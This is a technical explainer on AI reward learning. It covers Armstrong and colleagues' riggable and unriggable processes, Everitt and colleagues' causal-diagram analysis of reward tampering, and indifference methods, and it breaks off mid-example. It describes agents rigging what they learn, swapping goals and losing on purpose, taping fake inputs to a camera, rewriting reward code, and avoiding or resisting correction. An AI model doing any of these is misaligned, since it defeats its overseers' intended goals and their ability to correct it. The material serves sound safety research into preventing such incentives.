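An uninfluenceable process must be unriggable. If we substitute the equation for η into this sum, the policy appears only in Σₕ P(h | g, π, ξ) P(μ | h, ξ), the agent's expected future probability for μ. By conservation of expected evidence, this equals P(μ | g, ξ), the agent's current probability for μ, so the sum does not depend on the policy.

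An unriggable process also has a well-defined expected reward function after every partial history, because this expectation does not depend on the agent's future policy. The expected reward function is a martingale, meaning its average value after the next observation always equals its present value.

### One rule under three priors

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and permanently adopts the answer. The reward function for bankers, R_B, is easy to satisfy and always gives a reward of 10, while the one for doctors, R_D, always gives 1. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the father's. Under the rule ρ, which never changes, the child is certain of R_B after hearing "banker" and certain of R_D after hearing "doctor". Whether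 this rule is riggable depends on what the child believes about its parents.

| Child's prior | Expected probability of R_B if it asks the mother | If it asks the father | Property of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four, 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Under the first prior, the parents agree, and the child only has to discover their shared answer. The required η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD. Under the last prior, the child chooses its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother and earns 10, whereas asking the father would have earned it 1.

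The middle prior passes the test for unriggability, since either parent is equally likely to say "banker". But no suitable η exists, because it would have to give both R_B and R_D probability 1 in BD, which is impossible. If the mother says "banker", the environment is either BB or BD, and the child becomes certain of R_B, which requires η to give R_B probability 1 in both environments. If the father says "doctor", the environment is either BD or DD, and the same reasoning requires η to give R_D probability 1 in BD.

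For other priors, the mother says "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD) and the father with probability P(BB) + P(DB). The rule is therefore unriggable exactly when P(BD) = P(DB), and uninfluenceable only when both are zero. If the two probabilities differ by δ, the child can gain 9δ by asking the right parent.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with medical trials. A treatment can have no effect on any patient, or it can help some and harm others so that its average effect is zero. He guesses that uninfluenceability is like having no individual effect and that the paper's weaker condition is like having no average effect. The analogy fits the middle prior well. Asking the father instead of the mother changes the child's reward function from R_B to R_D in BD, from R_D to R_B in DB, and not at all in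 BB and DD. The average effect is zero only because BD and DB are equally likely.

This balance is easily upset. Suppose that under the middle prior the child can first learn from its mother's diary what she would say. If she would say "banker", it asks her. If she would say "doctor", it asks the father, who still has an even chance of saying "banker". The child now gets R_B with probability 0.75 and expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, instead of 5.5. Once the model includes the diary, the rule is riggable, because the definition must hold from every partial history but fails after the child has read the diary. Under the first prior the diary would be harmless, because it would tell the child what both parents think and the child would still expect 5.5.

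### A goal turned upside down

Even without a diary, an agent can exploit an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss determines both its side and its goal. After heads, it plays White and receives the reward function R_white, which equals 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. After tails, it plays Black and receives R_black, which equals 1 − R_white. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without changing the sides.

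| Coin | Side | Goal without the swap | Goal after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | White | R_white | R_black |
| Tails | Black | R_black | R_white |

The agent expects each goal with probability ½ whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent always gets the reward when its own side loses, and losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it. Suppose there are no draws and the agent wins 60% of the games it tries to win. It expects a reward of 0.6 without the swap, but can raise that to 1 by making the swap and then losing every game on purpose.

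Unriggability holds the average of the reward functions e(h) constant, but the value of a policy, V(π), is the average of e(h) *applied to h*. This value also depends on which reward functions are paired with which histories. The swap keeps the average goal the same but pairs each goal with the side from which it is easier to reach.

### Unriggable processes are almost uninfluenceable

In view of this example, it may be surprising that Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Theorem 4 states that for any process ρ that is unriggable for a prior ξ, there are another process ρ′ and another prior ξ′, possibly over a larger set of environments, such that

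- ξ′ gives every observation the same probability as ξ does, after every history and action;
- ρ and ρ′ have the same expected reward function after every complete history;
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The larger set can always be the set of all deterministic environments. A deterministic environment specifies what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions, including those it never takes. There are usually many more such environments than complete histories, which leaves plenty of freedom to choose each environment's reward function to produce the required averages.

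The proof builds these reward functions step by step. For the child with the middle prior, the expected reward function before it asks anybody is ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" would change this to R_B, a shift of ½R_B − ½R_D, and hearing "doctor" would cause the opposite shift. The reward function for an environment is the starting average plus the shifts for *both* parents' answers in that environment, although the child will hear only one of them.

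| Environment | Reward function under the new rule | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| BB | (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D | 14.5 |
| BD | (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D | 5.5 |
| DB | (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | (3/2)R_D − (1/2)R_B | −3.5 |

Suppose the mother says "banker". The environments BB and BD are then equally likely, and the expected reward function is

½[(3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D] + ½[(1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D] = R_B

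This is the same result as under the original rule, since the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10. If the father says "doctor", the average over BD and DD is R_D, which gives a reward of 1. The construction works because the shift from the parent the child did not ask is equally likely to go either way, so it averages to zero. Unriggability guarantees this balance for every action at every step. The prior ξ′ must also treat the answers to different actions as independent, so that one answer does not change the balance for the others.

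The equivalence holds only on average. The new rule gives each of the four environments in the table a goal that is neither R_B nor R_D, and in DD that goal subtracts half of the banker's reward. The weights 3/2 and −1/2 cannot be probabilities, so the rule does not express uncertainty about which of the original goals is correct. Armstrong and colleagues show that a rule assigning 2R_B to BB, 2R_D to DD and zero reward to the other two environments works equally well.

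The larger set may also have to contain environments that could not exist. In a variant of the example, both parents write down their answers, the child picks a parent, and both answers are then revealed. The child adopts the answer of the parent it picked. By the end it knows which environment it is in, so the single environment BD would have to yield R_B if the child picked the mother and R_D if it picked the father. To avoid this, the proof adds twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. With the four real ones, this makes sixteen environments, each with probability 1/16. The impossible environments balance one another, so the forecasts of what the child will see remain correct.

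Theorem 4 also preserves behaviour, including bad behaviour. Two processes with the same expected reward function give every policy the same value, so the uninfluenceable version of the chess agent has just as much reason to make the swap and lose on purpose. A construction that is simpler than the one in the proof, and is not in the paper, shows how this happens. Imagine two environments, each with probability ½. In one, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the goals alone and tails if it swaps them. In the other, it does the reverse. The coin still lands heads half the time after either action, so together these environments give the same observation probabilities as a fair coin. But the goal is now R_white throughout the first environment and R_black throughout the second, so the original rule has become uninfluenceable. In this version, the swap changes the agent's side but not its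 goal, and the agent still ends up on the side from which it can reach that goal by losing.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* worries about cases of this kind. He argues that if the real environment clearly lets an agent influence its reward function, a prior that rules this out may contain some very strange assumptions, which could lead to unsafe or wasteful behaviour. He had looked for a simple example but found none that satisfied him. The chess agent whose choice decides how a coin will land seems to be such an example.

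### Losing by every standard

A riggable process can have worse results than a swapped goal. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function.

| Reward function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| R_B | 9 | 10 |
| R_D | 0 | 1 |

Both reward functions favour asking the father. But if the child asks the father, it will learn R_D and earn 1, and if it asks the mother, it will learn R_B and earn 9, so it asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her reduced its reward by any amount less than 9, because it is choosing between the top-left and bottom-right entries of the table.

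Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another if, from some history onwards, every outcome it can lead to is worse than every outcome of the other policy, according to every reward function that ρ could select. They prove in Theorem 7 that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. It changes the rewards but not how the agent learns which reward function to pursue.

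The proof that every riggable process has such a relabelling starts from the longest history after which the agent can still rig the process. At that point, two actions lead to different expected reward functions. The proof then defines new rewards so that every function gives 1 more after one action, but the other action leads the agent to expect a function that gives 2 more. For the child without the penalty, the new version of R_B gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the new version of R_D gives −1 and 0. The child asks the mother, learns R_B and receives 1. If it had asked the father, it would have learned R_D and received 0.

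The theorem shows that nothing in the structure of a riggable process prevents such a sacrifice, so whether an agent makes one depends on the particular rewards. The child makes no sacrifice in the original example, because without a penalty, asking the mother is no worse than asking the father under either function.

Proposition 6 states that, for unriggable processes, the best policy never sacrifices reward with certainty. If it did, then for each reward function R there would be a threshold below every outcome of the alternative policy and above every outcome of the best one. Because the process is unriggable, the two policies have the same expected reward function, and Armstrong and colleagues infer that they also have the same average threshold. The alternative policy would then score above that average and the best policy below it, which contradicts the assumption that the best policy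 is best.

The inference about the average threshold needs a further assumption, because two different mixtures of reward functions can have the same average. In a counterexample that is not in the paper, an agent takes action a or b and then sees the result of a fair coin flip. The process selects R₁ after a and heads, R₂ after a and tails, R₃ after b and heads, and R₄ after b and tails.

| Reward function | a, heads | a, tails | b, heads | b, tails |
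|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| R₂ | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R₃ | 5 | 5 | 4 | −4 |
| R₄ | 5 | 5 | −4 | 4 |

The average of R₁ and R₂ gives 5 after a and 0 after b, and so does the average of R₃ and R₄, so the process is unriggable by the paper's definition. Action a earns 1 however the coin lands, and b earns 4, so the agent chooses b. But in every row, both outcomes of a are better than both outcomes of b. The best policy therefore sacrifices reward with certainty, even though the process is unriggable.

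The proof does work if the expected probability of each reward function, not just the average function, is the same under every policy. The thresholds then have the same weights under both policies. Every uninfluenceable process meets this stricter condition. So does every unriggable process with only two candidate reward functions, such as the child's, because the average of two different functions determines their weights. The half of Theorem 7 that relies on Proposition 6 also needs this stricter condition. The other half, that every riggable process has a relabelling with a certain sacrifice, holds as stated.

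### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the example on a four-by-three grid. The father is one step west of the agent's starting square and the mother is two steps east. A pile of money one step north gives a reward of 10 under R_B, and a stethoscope one step south gives a reward of 1 under R_D. Every turn reduces the reward by 0.1 under both functions. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer determines its reward function. If it asks neither parent, each function keeps a probability of ½. The episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope or walks into a wall.

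They compared a standard agent, which uses this rule, with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is whatever the mother *would* say if asked. In the table, the nominal value is the standard agent's score under its own rule, and the true value is the score for the same behaviour under the mother's answer, which they took as correct.

| Prior | Standard agent's best policy | Nominal value | True value | Counterfactual agent's value |
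|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD for certain | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| DD for certain | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four, 1/4 each | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| BB and DD, 1/2 each | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent's rule gives R_B full probability only after the agent has heard the answer, so the agent spends four extra turns walking to the mother and back. The detour is a certain sacrifice of the kind in Theorem 7, because it lowers the agent's reward by 0.4 under either reward function.

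In the second case, the standard agent avoids learning by not asking either parent. It knows that both would say "doctor", which would leave it with a reward of at most 1. If it asks neither, its rule still gives R_B a probability of ½, so taking the money has an expected value of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct function, R_D, taking the money earns nothing and incurs the 0.1 penalty for one step.

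With all four environments equally likely, the process is unriggable, but the agent can still choose which parent to ask. Both are equally likely to say "banker", so it asks the father, who is nearer. Half the time the parents agree, and it earns 5.2 on average. The other half they disagree, and it earns −0.3 by the mother's standard, so its overall average is (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks further and earns 5.0. When the parents always agree, as in the last row, the father's answer is as good as the mother's and the two agents behave identically.

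The loss in the third row depends on treating the mother as the authority. Nothing in the gridworld itself makes her better informed than the father. If his answer were correct, the standard agent would actually earn 5.2, and the agent that listens to the mother would earn (5.0 − 0.5) / 2 = 2.25. An unriggable process can let the agent choose whichever authority is more convenient, and whether this does harm depends on which authority is right.

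The agents learned their policies by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state by trial and error. Each state combined the agent's square with one of three beliefs, giving 36 states, and Armstrong and colleagues ran each set-up 1,000 times. One can calculate all the values in the table by hand, so the experiment mainly checks whether an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies. Q-learning found them, although it learned slowly when all four environments were equally likely.

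### How this relates to consistency-preserving actions

Neither paper makes the following comparison with Everitt and Hutter's consistency condition. By Lemma 13, the agent's expected posterior for each utility function after any CP action equals its prior, so an agent restricted to CP actions has an unriggable learning process in the one-shot model. Everitt and Hutter remove the actions that would rig the process, whereas Armstrong and colleagues require a process that no action could rig.

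A CP agent's learning can still be influenceable. For example, one chess program's pool contains u₁, which assigns −1 to a loss, and u₂, which assigns 1. If the two are equally likely, losing with an inverted sensor is CP, as the recalculated chess example showed.

| True utility function | Reading from the intact sensor | Program learns | Reading from the inverted sensor | Program learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
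| u₁ | −1 | u₁ | 1 | u₂ |
| u₂ | 1 | u₂ | −1 | u₁ |

With the inverted sensor, the program always becomes certain of the wrong function. This has the same structure as the coin flip, where the swap reverses the goal in each case but leaves the average unchanged.

In the one-shot model the program gains nothing by this, because a loss is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0 with either sensor. The utility functions score the state, which is already settled when the reading arrives, and the CP condition holds separately for each state, so what the program learns about u₁ and u₂ cannot depend on how good the state is. In the coin flip, by contrast, the agent learns its goal before it plays, so it can fit its play to the goal.

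However, having a later move is not enough for the agent to benefit from inverting the sensor. If the chess program went on to a second game, it would still expect to play for u₁ half the time and for u₂ the other half, from the same starting position. It would therefore expect no gain from the inverted sensor, although it would pursue the wrong goal in every case. The agent gains from the inversion in the coin-flip example because the coin also decides which side it plays. The evidence about the goal then also carries information about the agent's circumstances, so inverting that evidence changes which goal the agent gets in which circumstances.

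Everitt and Hutter list a sequential version of their result among their open questions. The coin flip shows that conserving the average belief is too weak a condition for such a version. The swap would pass the basic form of the many-step test in their 2018 report, because the expected probability of R_white is ½ with or without it. But it violates Armstrong's stronger principle, which must hold given any fact. Given that the coin lands heads, the probability of R_white is 1 without the swap and 0 with it.

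### Uninfluenceable but wrong

An uninfluenceable process can still teach the agent the wrong goal. Suppose the child's parents always agree and the child adopts the *opposite* of whatever they say. The correct reward function under this rule still depends only on the environment, so the rule is as uninfluenceable as the original one. The definitions rule out the agent steering its own learning, but the designer still has to choose what the agent learns from.

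The commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a more troubling case, in which the rule assigns probability 1, after every history, to a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. No action can change this probability, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile. The commenter concludes that the definition needs further constraints, perhaps from a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. The agent in this case pursues a badly chosen goal that happens to depend on its teacher. Strictly speaking, it does not manipulate its evidence, because it has nothing left to learn.

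Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are demanding. A process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent's actions affect what those people do. To avoid this, the designer must specify a great deal rigorously in advance. Even the rule "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the agent can apply to the world it observes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and to change later. In the child's case, a small difference δ between P(BD) and P(DB) makes rigging worth only 9δ, so a slight bias creates only a slight incentive to rig the process. This calculation assumes that the child cannot read the diary.

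## Designs that remove the agent's influence over its reward

A designer who wants an uninfluenceable learning process must build one and keep the agent from tampering with the system that runs it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a graph of the agent's situation to find routes by which its actions could affect its reward, and compares designs that remove the unwanted ones.

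### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows never form a loop. It has three kinds of node:

- A decision node, drawn as a square, is an action that the agent chooses.
- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is a quantity that the agent maximises, such as the reward at one step.
- A chance node, drawn as a circle, is anything else, such as the state of the world.

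A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y. Dotted arrows lead into decision nodes and show what the agent knows when it chooses. The designer makes most of the assumptions by leaving arrows out, because a missing arrow from X to Y means that X cannot directly affect Y.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. Influencing a variable X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision node to a utility node. If no such path exists, the designer can rule out the goal without knowing any probabilities. A path makes the goal possible but not certain, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another.

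For agents that make a single decision, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove that no test based on the graph alone could do better. Whenever the path exists, some choice of probabilities and payoffs gives the agent the incentive. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and maximises clicks. Its designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but they don't want polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. The graph contains the path

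posts → user's later opinions → clicks

so an incentive to change opinions is possible. Suppose the designers instead rewarded the clicks that a fixed model of the user's *original* opinions predicts. The path would disappear, although the posts could still change the user's opinions as a side effect.

If every path from X to a utility node passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence X is to make X more informative about something else. For example, a household robot that asks its owner a question influences what the owner says in order to get information.

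### Tampering with the function and tampering with its input

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the reward at time t is R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state and Θ_t is the reward function the system is running at time t. This may differ from the intended reward function, Θ\*. The user hopes Θ_t will come to match Θ\* as long as certain conditions hold, for example that nobody rewrites the code and the agent doesn't dodge corrections.

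An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences Θ_t by making one of these conditions fail, for example by writing its own software update containing a reward function that always returns the maximum. It tampers with the function's input if it leaves the function alone but feeds it false information about the state, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

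In the running example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, but the initial reward function reverses these preferences. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. Stepping on either of two other squares flips the sign of a reward, one for rocks and the other for diamonds. The table gives the reward per step for three possible results, assuming one diamond and two rocks.

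| In the goal area | Both signs set to +1 | Initial function | Intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and both rocks | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A standard reinforcement-learning agent sets both signs to +1 and collects everything. Its observed reward is the highest in the table, but the user would score the result at −1. This happens because the agent's first action changes the function that calculates its next reward, shown in the diagram as the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

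### Scoring the future by the present reward function

One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2007 for an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. At time k, the agent scores every simulated future with the reward function it has now. It maximises

Σₜ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σₜ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where t runs over the steps after k. This removes the arrows from later reward functions to the rewards that the agent is maximising. The agent also cannot affect Θ_k, which was already in place before it acted.

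However, at the next step the agent will use Θ_{k+1}, which may be a different function. The agent could push rocks into the goal area for a while and then, after a correction, push them all out again. Its response to this possibility depends on whether it plans for the change.

If it does, a longer path, A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, remains. By changing its later reward function, the agent changes its later actions, and so the states that its present function scores. In the grid, the agent expects 2 per step if it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it meets the user, it will later gather only the diamond, which its present function scores at −1. So it avoids the user and leaves its reward function unchanged.

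If the agent ignores the change, it plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions. It expects a reward of 2 per step whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to seek or avoid correction. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced this method in 2016 to make agents safe to interrupt. Everitt and colleagues report that such an agent gathers diamonds as intended. But it does so because the user stands on its direct route. If the user stood in a far corner, an indifferent agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

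These results rest on assumptions that appear in the diagram as missing arrows:

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. Only the agent that plans for changes needs this assumption.
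- Rewards depend on the state and not on which reward function is installed at the time.

### Which value functions preserve a goal

The agent that plans for the change is the "realistic" agent of the 2016 paper on self-modification by Everitt and colleagues. That paper's three agents differ in two places in the formula for the value of an action. Let h be the history, a the action, e the next observation and γ the discount factor. The realistic agent uses

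Q(h, a) = E[u_t(h, a, e) + γ V_t(h, a, e; π_{t+1})]

where u_t is its present utility function and π_{t+1} is the policy it will have after the action. The ignorant agent replaces π_{t+1} with its present policy. The hedonistic agent replaces u_t with u_{t+1}, the utility function it will have after the action, and does the same at every later step.

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. With γ = 0.9, the hedonistic agent values this plan at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest value possible (Theorem 14). In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep collecting that utility. The realistic agent judges the plan by how many games it would win afterwards. It would win fewer because after the change it would be satisfied with any move, so it leaves its utility function alone.

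The theorem that realistic agents make only safe modifications assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about its next observation nor any of its utility functions depend on whether it has modified itself. The designer does not have to penalize self-modification, which is convenient because some modifications, such as faster code with the same behaviour, are welcome. But the theorem covers only changes to the agent. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it does not rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. They also warn that a realistic agent may modify itself so that it never explores, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

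The 2016 paper treats ignorance as a defect, whereas the 2021 paper offers much the same property as a design option. The papers differ because the 2016 paper measures performance by the initial utility function and assumes this function is correct, so the agent should protect it. In the grid, the initial function is wrong, and an agent that protects it keeps gathering rocks. The choice depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage to the reward function or about losing the ability to change it.

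### Learning a goal that lies out of reach

An agent can also welcome correction if it aims to maximize the intended reward function Θ\* and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about that function. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. In the diagram, Θ\* has arrows to the user's data and to the rewards, but no arrow leads from an action to Θ\*. The agent can still affect the data, but every path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. Its only possible instrumental goal for the data is therefore to make them more informative.

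The household robot that is 60% sure its owner wants tea shows how the designs differ. The values 0.55 and 0.85 come from the earlier calculation. An agent that ignores the change expects to serve tea whatever it hears, so asking makes no difference to it.

| Design | Value of asking | Value of serving tea now | Asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present function, plans for the change | 0.55 | 0.6 | No |
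| Present function, ignores the change | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Direct learning | 0.85 | 0.6 | Yes |

A programmer can easily build the middle agent by mistake, by estimating Θ\* from the data collected so far and scoring every simulated future with that estimate. For direct learning, the program must also work out what the agent would learn in each simulated future and use that to score it.

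Direct learning needs versions of the same assumptions. The user's data must not affect the state or the rewards directly, and must carry no information about how the world works beyond what they reveal about Θ\*. The main drawback is that the designer has to supply the likelihood, which is the probability of each possible piece of data for each possible Θ\*. The agent cannot learn it from experience because it never observes Θ\* or the true rewards. One proposal assumes that the user acts roughly rationally in pursuit of the intended task, but this assumption does not cover data the agent has corrupted.

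An agent with a wrong likelihood has no reason, by its own probabilities, to steer its beliefs, but it can still choose badly. Suppose the robot's likelihood treats a recording of the owner saying "coffee" as a new answer from the owner. The robot then thinks there is a 75% chance that the recording will say "tea", and it values playing the recording at 0.85, the same as asking the owner. If the recording is closer than the owner, the robot plays it, hears "coffee", becomes certain and serves coffee, which is right only 40% of the time.

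The remaining goal, to get more information, can also cause harm, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. An agent with a faulty likelihood may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. They suggest combining the designs, so that the agent learns Θ\* but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. It would then have no incentive to stop the user from replacing a learning process that began to cause trouble.

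### Rewarding beliefs about the state

None of these designs protects the reward function's input. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area. The agent influences its reward along the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, where O is the observation and Θᴼ is the relation between the observation and the facts that matter for the task.

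An agent that navigates with the same camera its reward function uses has some reason to keep that camera clear, as Hibbard's switch example showed. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent no longer has that reason.

In principle, a reward function that depends on the entire history of actions and observations can solve the problem by giving reward only while the agent follows one particular successful policy. In the grid, it would reward one step up, then steps to the right, then standing still. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is of little practical use, because a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly.

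Their more practical proposal builds on Hibbard's model-based utility functions. An agent that plans ahead keeps a belief state, a summary of its history from which it predicts what it will observe. The reward function can score this belief state instead of the latest observation. An agent that remembers taping four fake diamonds to its lens has no reason to believe that there are four real ones. It also needs accurate beliefs about the real diamonds to predict what it would see if it cleared its view.

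The reward now depends on how the agent encodes its beliefs, and that encoding can change. Suppose one version of the agent's model writes "90% sure of state 1, 10% sure of state 2" as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version writes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent may plan for such changes or ignore them, as with changes to the reward function. An agent that plans for them may try to preserve its model, which could mean resisting further training. For an agent that ignores them, no path leads from its actions through later models to its reward, provided that the model is private and the reward function stays fixed.

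That result covers tampering with the model, but the graphical test cannot rule out tampering with the camera input, because the full diagram still contains a path from the agent's action through the camera, the observation and the belief state to the reward. The solution also requires that the reward function correctly determine from the belief state whether the agent has actually done the task. If it gives the wrong reward for some belief states, the agent may be able to gain reward by entering them. And if the observations contain no information about how the task is going, the belief state won't either.

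### What the user would have said

Armstrong and his co-authors instead start with a learning process that the agent can manipulate and look for ways to repair it. The counterfactual method makes the agent learn what the process would have selected if the agent had followed a fixed default policy.

In the envelope example, this is the instruction to maximise the reward that somebody would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent gains nothing by writing its own note, just as it gains nothing by forging one from an hour ago.

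Armstrong and colleagues give a general formula. For a learning process ρ, a default policy π and an environment μ, the repaired process gives the reward function R the probability

P(R | η, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The repaired process computes the probability of each complete history h if the default policy ran in μ, then averages ρ's outputs for those histories, weighted by those probabilities. This average depends only on μ, so the repaired process is uninfluenceable.

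In the gridworld experiment, the default policy for the child choosing between banking and medicine was to ask the mother. Suppose the default is instead to ask a parent chosen by coin toss. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the repaired process gives each career a probability of ½, whichever parent the child actually asks. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely and the mother says "banker", two equally likely environments remain. Both parents favour banking in one, and they disagree in the other, so the probability of banking is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, compared with 1 under the original rule.

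The default policy therefore partly determines the outcome. When the parents are known to disagree, the child becomes a banker if the default is to ask the mother and a doctor if the default is to ask the father. The designer has to choose the default, and the method provides no guidance for choosing it well.

Everitt and colleagues include the same method among their designs and draw it as two linked copies of the diagram, one for what happens and one for what would have happened. In their grid, the default policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would then have asked for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The designer does not need to write a likelihood if the agent can learn how people come to make corrections and the same mechanism operates in both copies. However, the agent may ignore a correction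 that the user really makes if the user would not have made it under the default policy.

### Compensating the agent for a change

People who want to control an agent as events unfold need it to respond to the instructions they actually give. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several ways to achieve this without giving the agent a motive to influence those instructions.

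One example is a robot at a concert venue. At the entrance it decides who gets a wristband for buying alcohol, and later it serves drinks. Half the visitors are old enough to drink, and a visitor's appearance correctly suggests whether they are two times in three. The robot loses 1 unit of reward if it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of visitors, and the robot loses 1 unit if the check finds that it made the wrong wristband decision. At the bar, it earns 1 unit for each drink served to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink served to someone without one.

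If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it earns 149/300, or about 0.50 per visitor. Giving one to everybody earns 0.99, so the robot does that, which turns visitors who don't look old enough into customers.

Compensation removes the motive. The robot should maximise the entrance reward R at first and the bar reward R′ afterwards. At the moment of the change, it receives a one-time payment

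C = V\*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

where h is the history up to that point. V\*(R, h) is the most the robot could have expected to earn in total under the old reward, and V(R′, h) is what it expects to earn under the new one. The robot then maximises R′ + C. The table works this out for visitors whom the robot did not ask for identification.

| Visitor arrives at the bar | V\*(R, h) | V(R′, h) | C | V(R′, h) + C |
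|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a wristband, no penalty | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Without a wristband, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a wristband, after a penalty | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Without a wristband, after a penalty | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last column always equals V\*(R, h), because V(R′, h) cancels. At the entrance, the robot therefore gains nothing from future drinks and gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. At the bar, the robot can no longer affect C, so it maximises R′ and serves everyone who has a wristband.

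The method is attractive because the designer does not need to understand R or R′ in detail. But someone has to calculate both values from the same model of the world that the robot uses. Suppose the payment undervalues each wristband by ε. For a visitor who looks under age, giving a wristband adds 1/300 to the robot's expected penalties and raises by 0.99 the chance that the visitor reaches the bar with one. The robot therefore goes back to giving everyone a wristband once ε exceeds about 0.0034.

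Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting C, so it has no incentive to preserve it. They suggest multiplying V(R′, h) in the formula by slightly less than 1, which would give the agent a small incentive to keep C and probably would not otherwise change its behaviour.

Another method counts only the drinks served to visitors whom a human has checked. The robot earns 1 for serving a checked adult and loses 1 for serving a checked minor. It cannot influence whom the human checks, and it usually cannot tell who was checked. So it treats every visitor as possibly checked, and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

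All these methods are meant to make an agent indifferent to being redirected. Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguish this indifference from corrigibility, under which the agent would actively help people guide it towards a better reward.

### Balancing the average by algebra

Unriggability is an equation about averages, so one can also satisfy it by adding whatever is missing. In an appendix, Armstrong and colleagues start with the reward function that the agent would expect to learn under a default policy. Whenever an action would shift this expectation, they add a correction to every reward function that the agent could learn after that action:

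T = (expected reward function before the action) − (expected reward function after it)

In their example, action a always leads the agent to learn R. Action a′ leads it to learn R or R′, depending on a fair coin. If a is the default, the expectation before acting is R. After a′ it would be ½R + ½R′, so the correction is

T = R − (½R + ½R′) = ½R − ½R′

With this correction, the agent learns the following after a′:

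- If the coin selects R, it learns R + T = (3/2)R − (1/2)R′.
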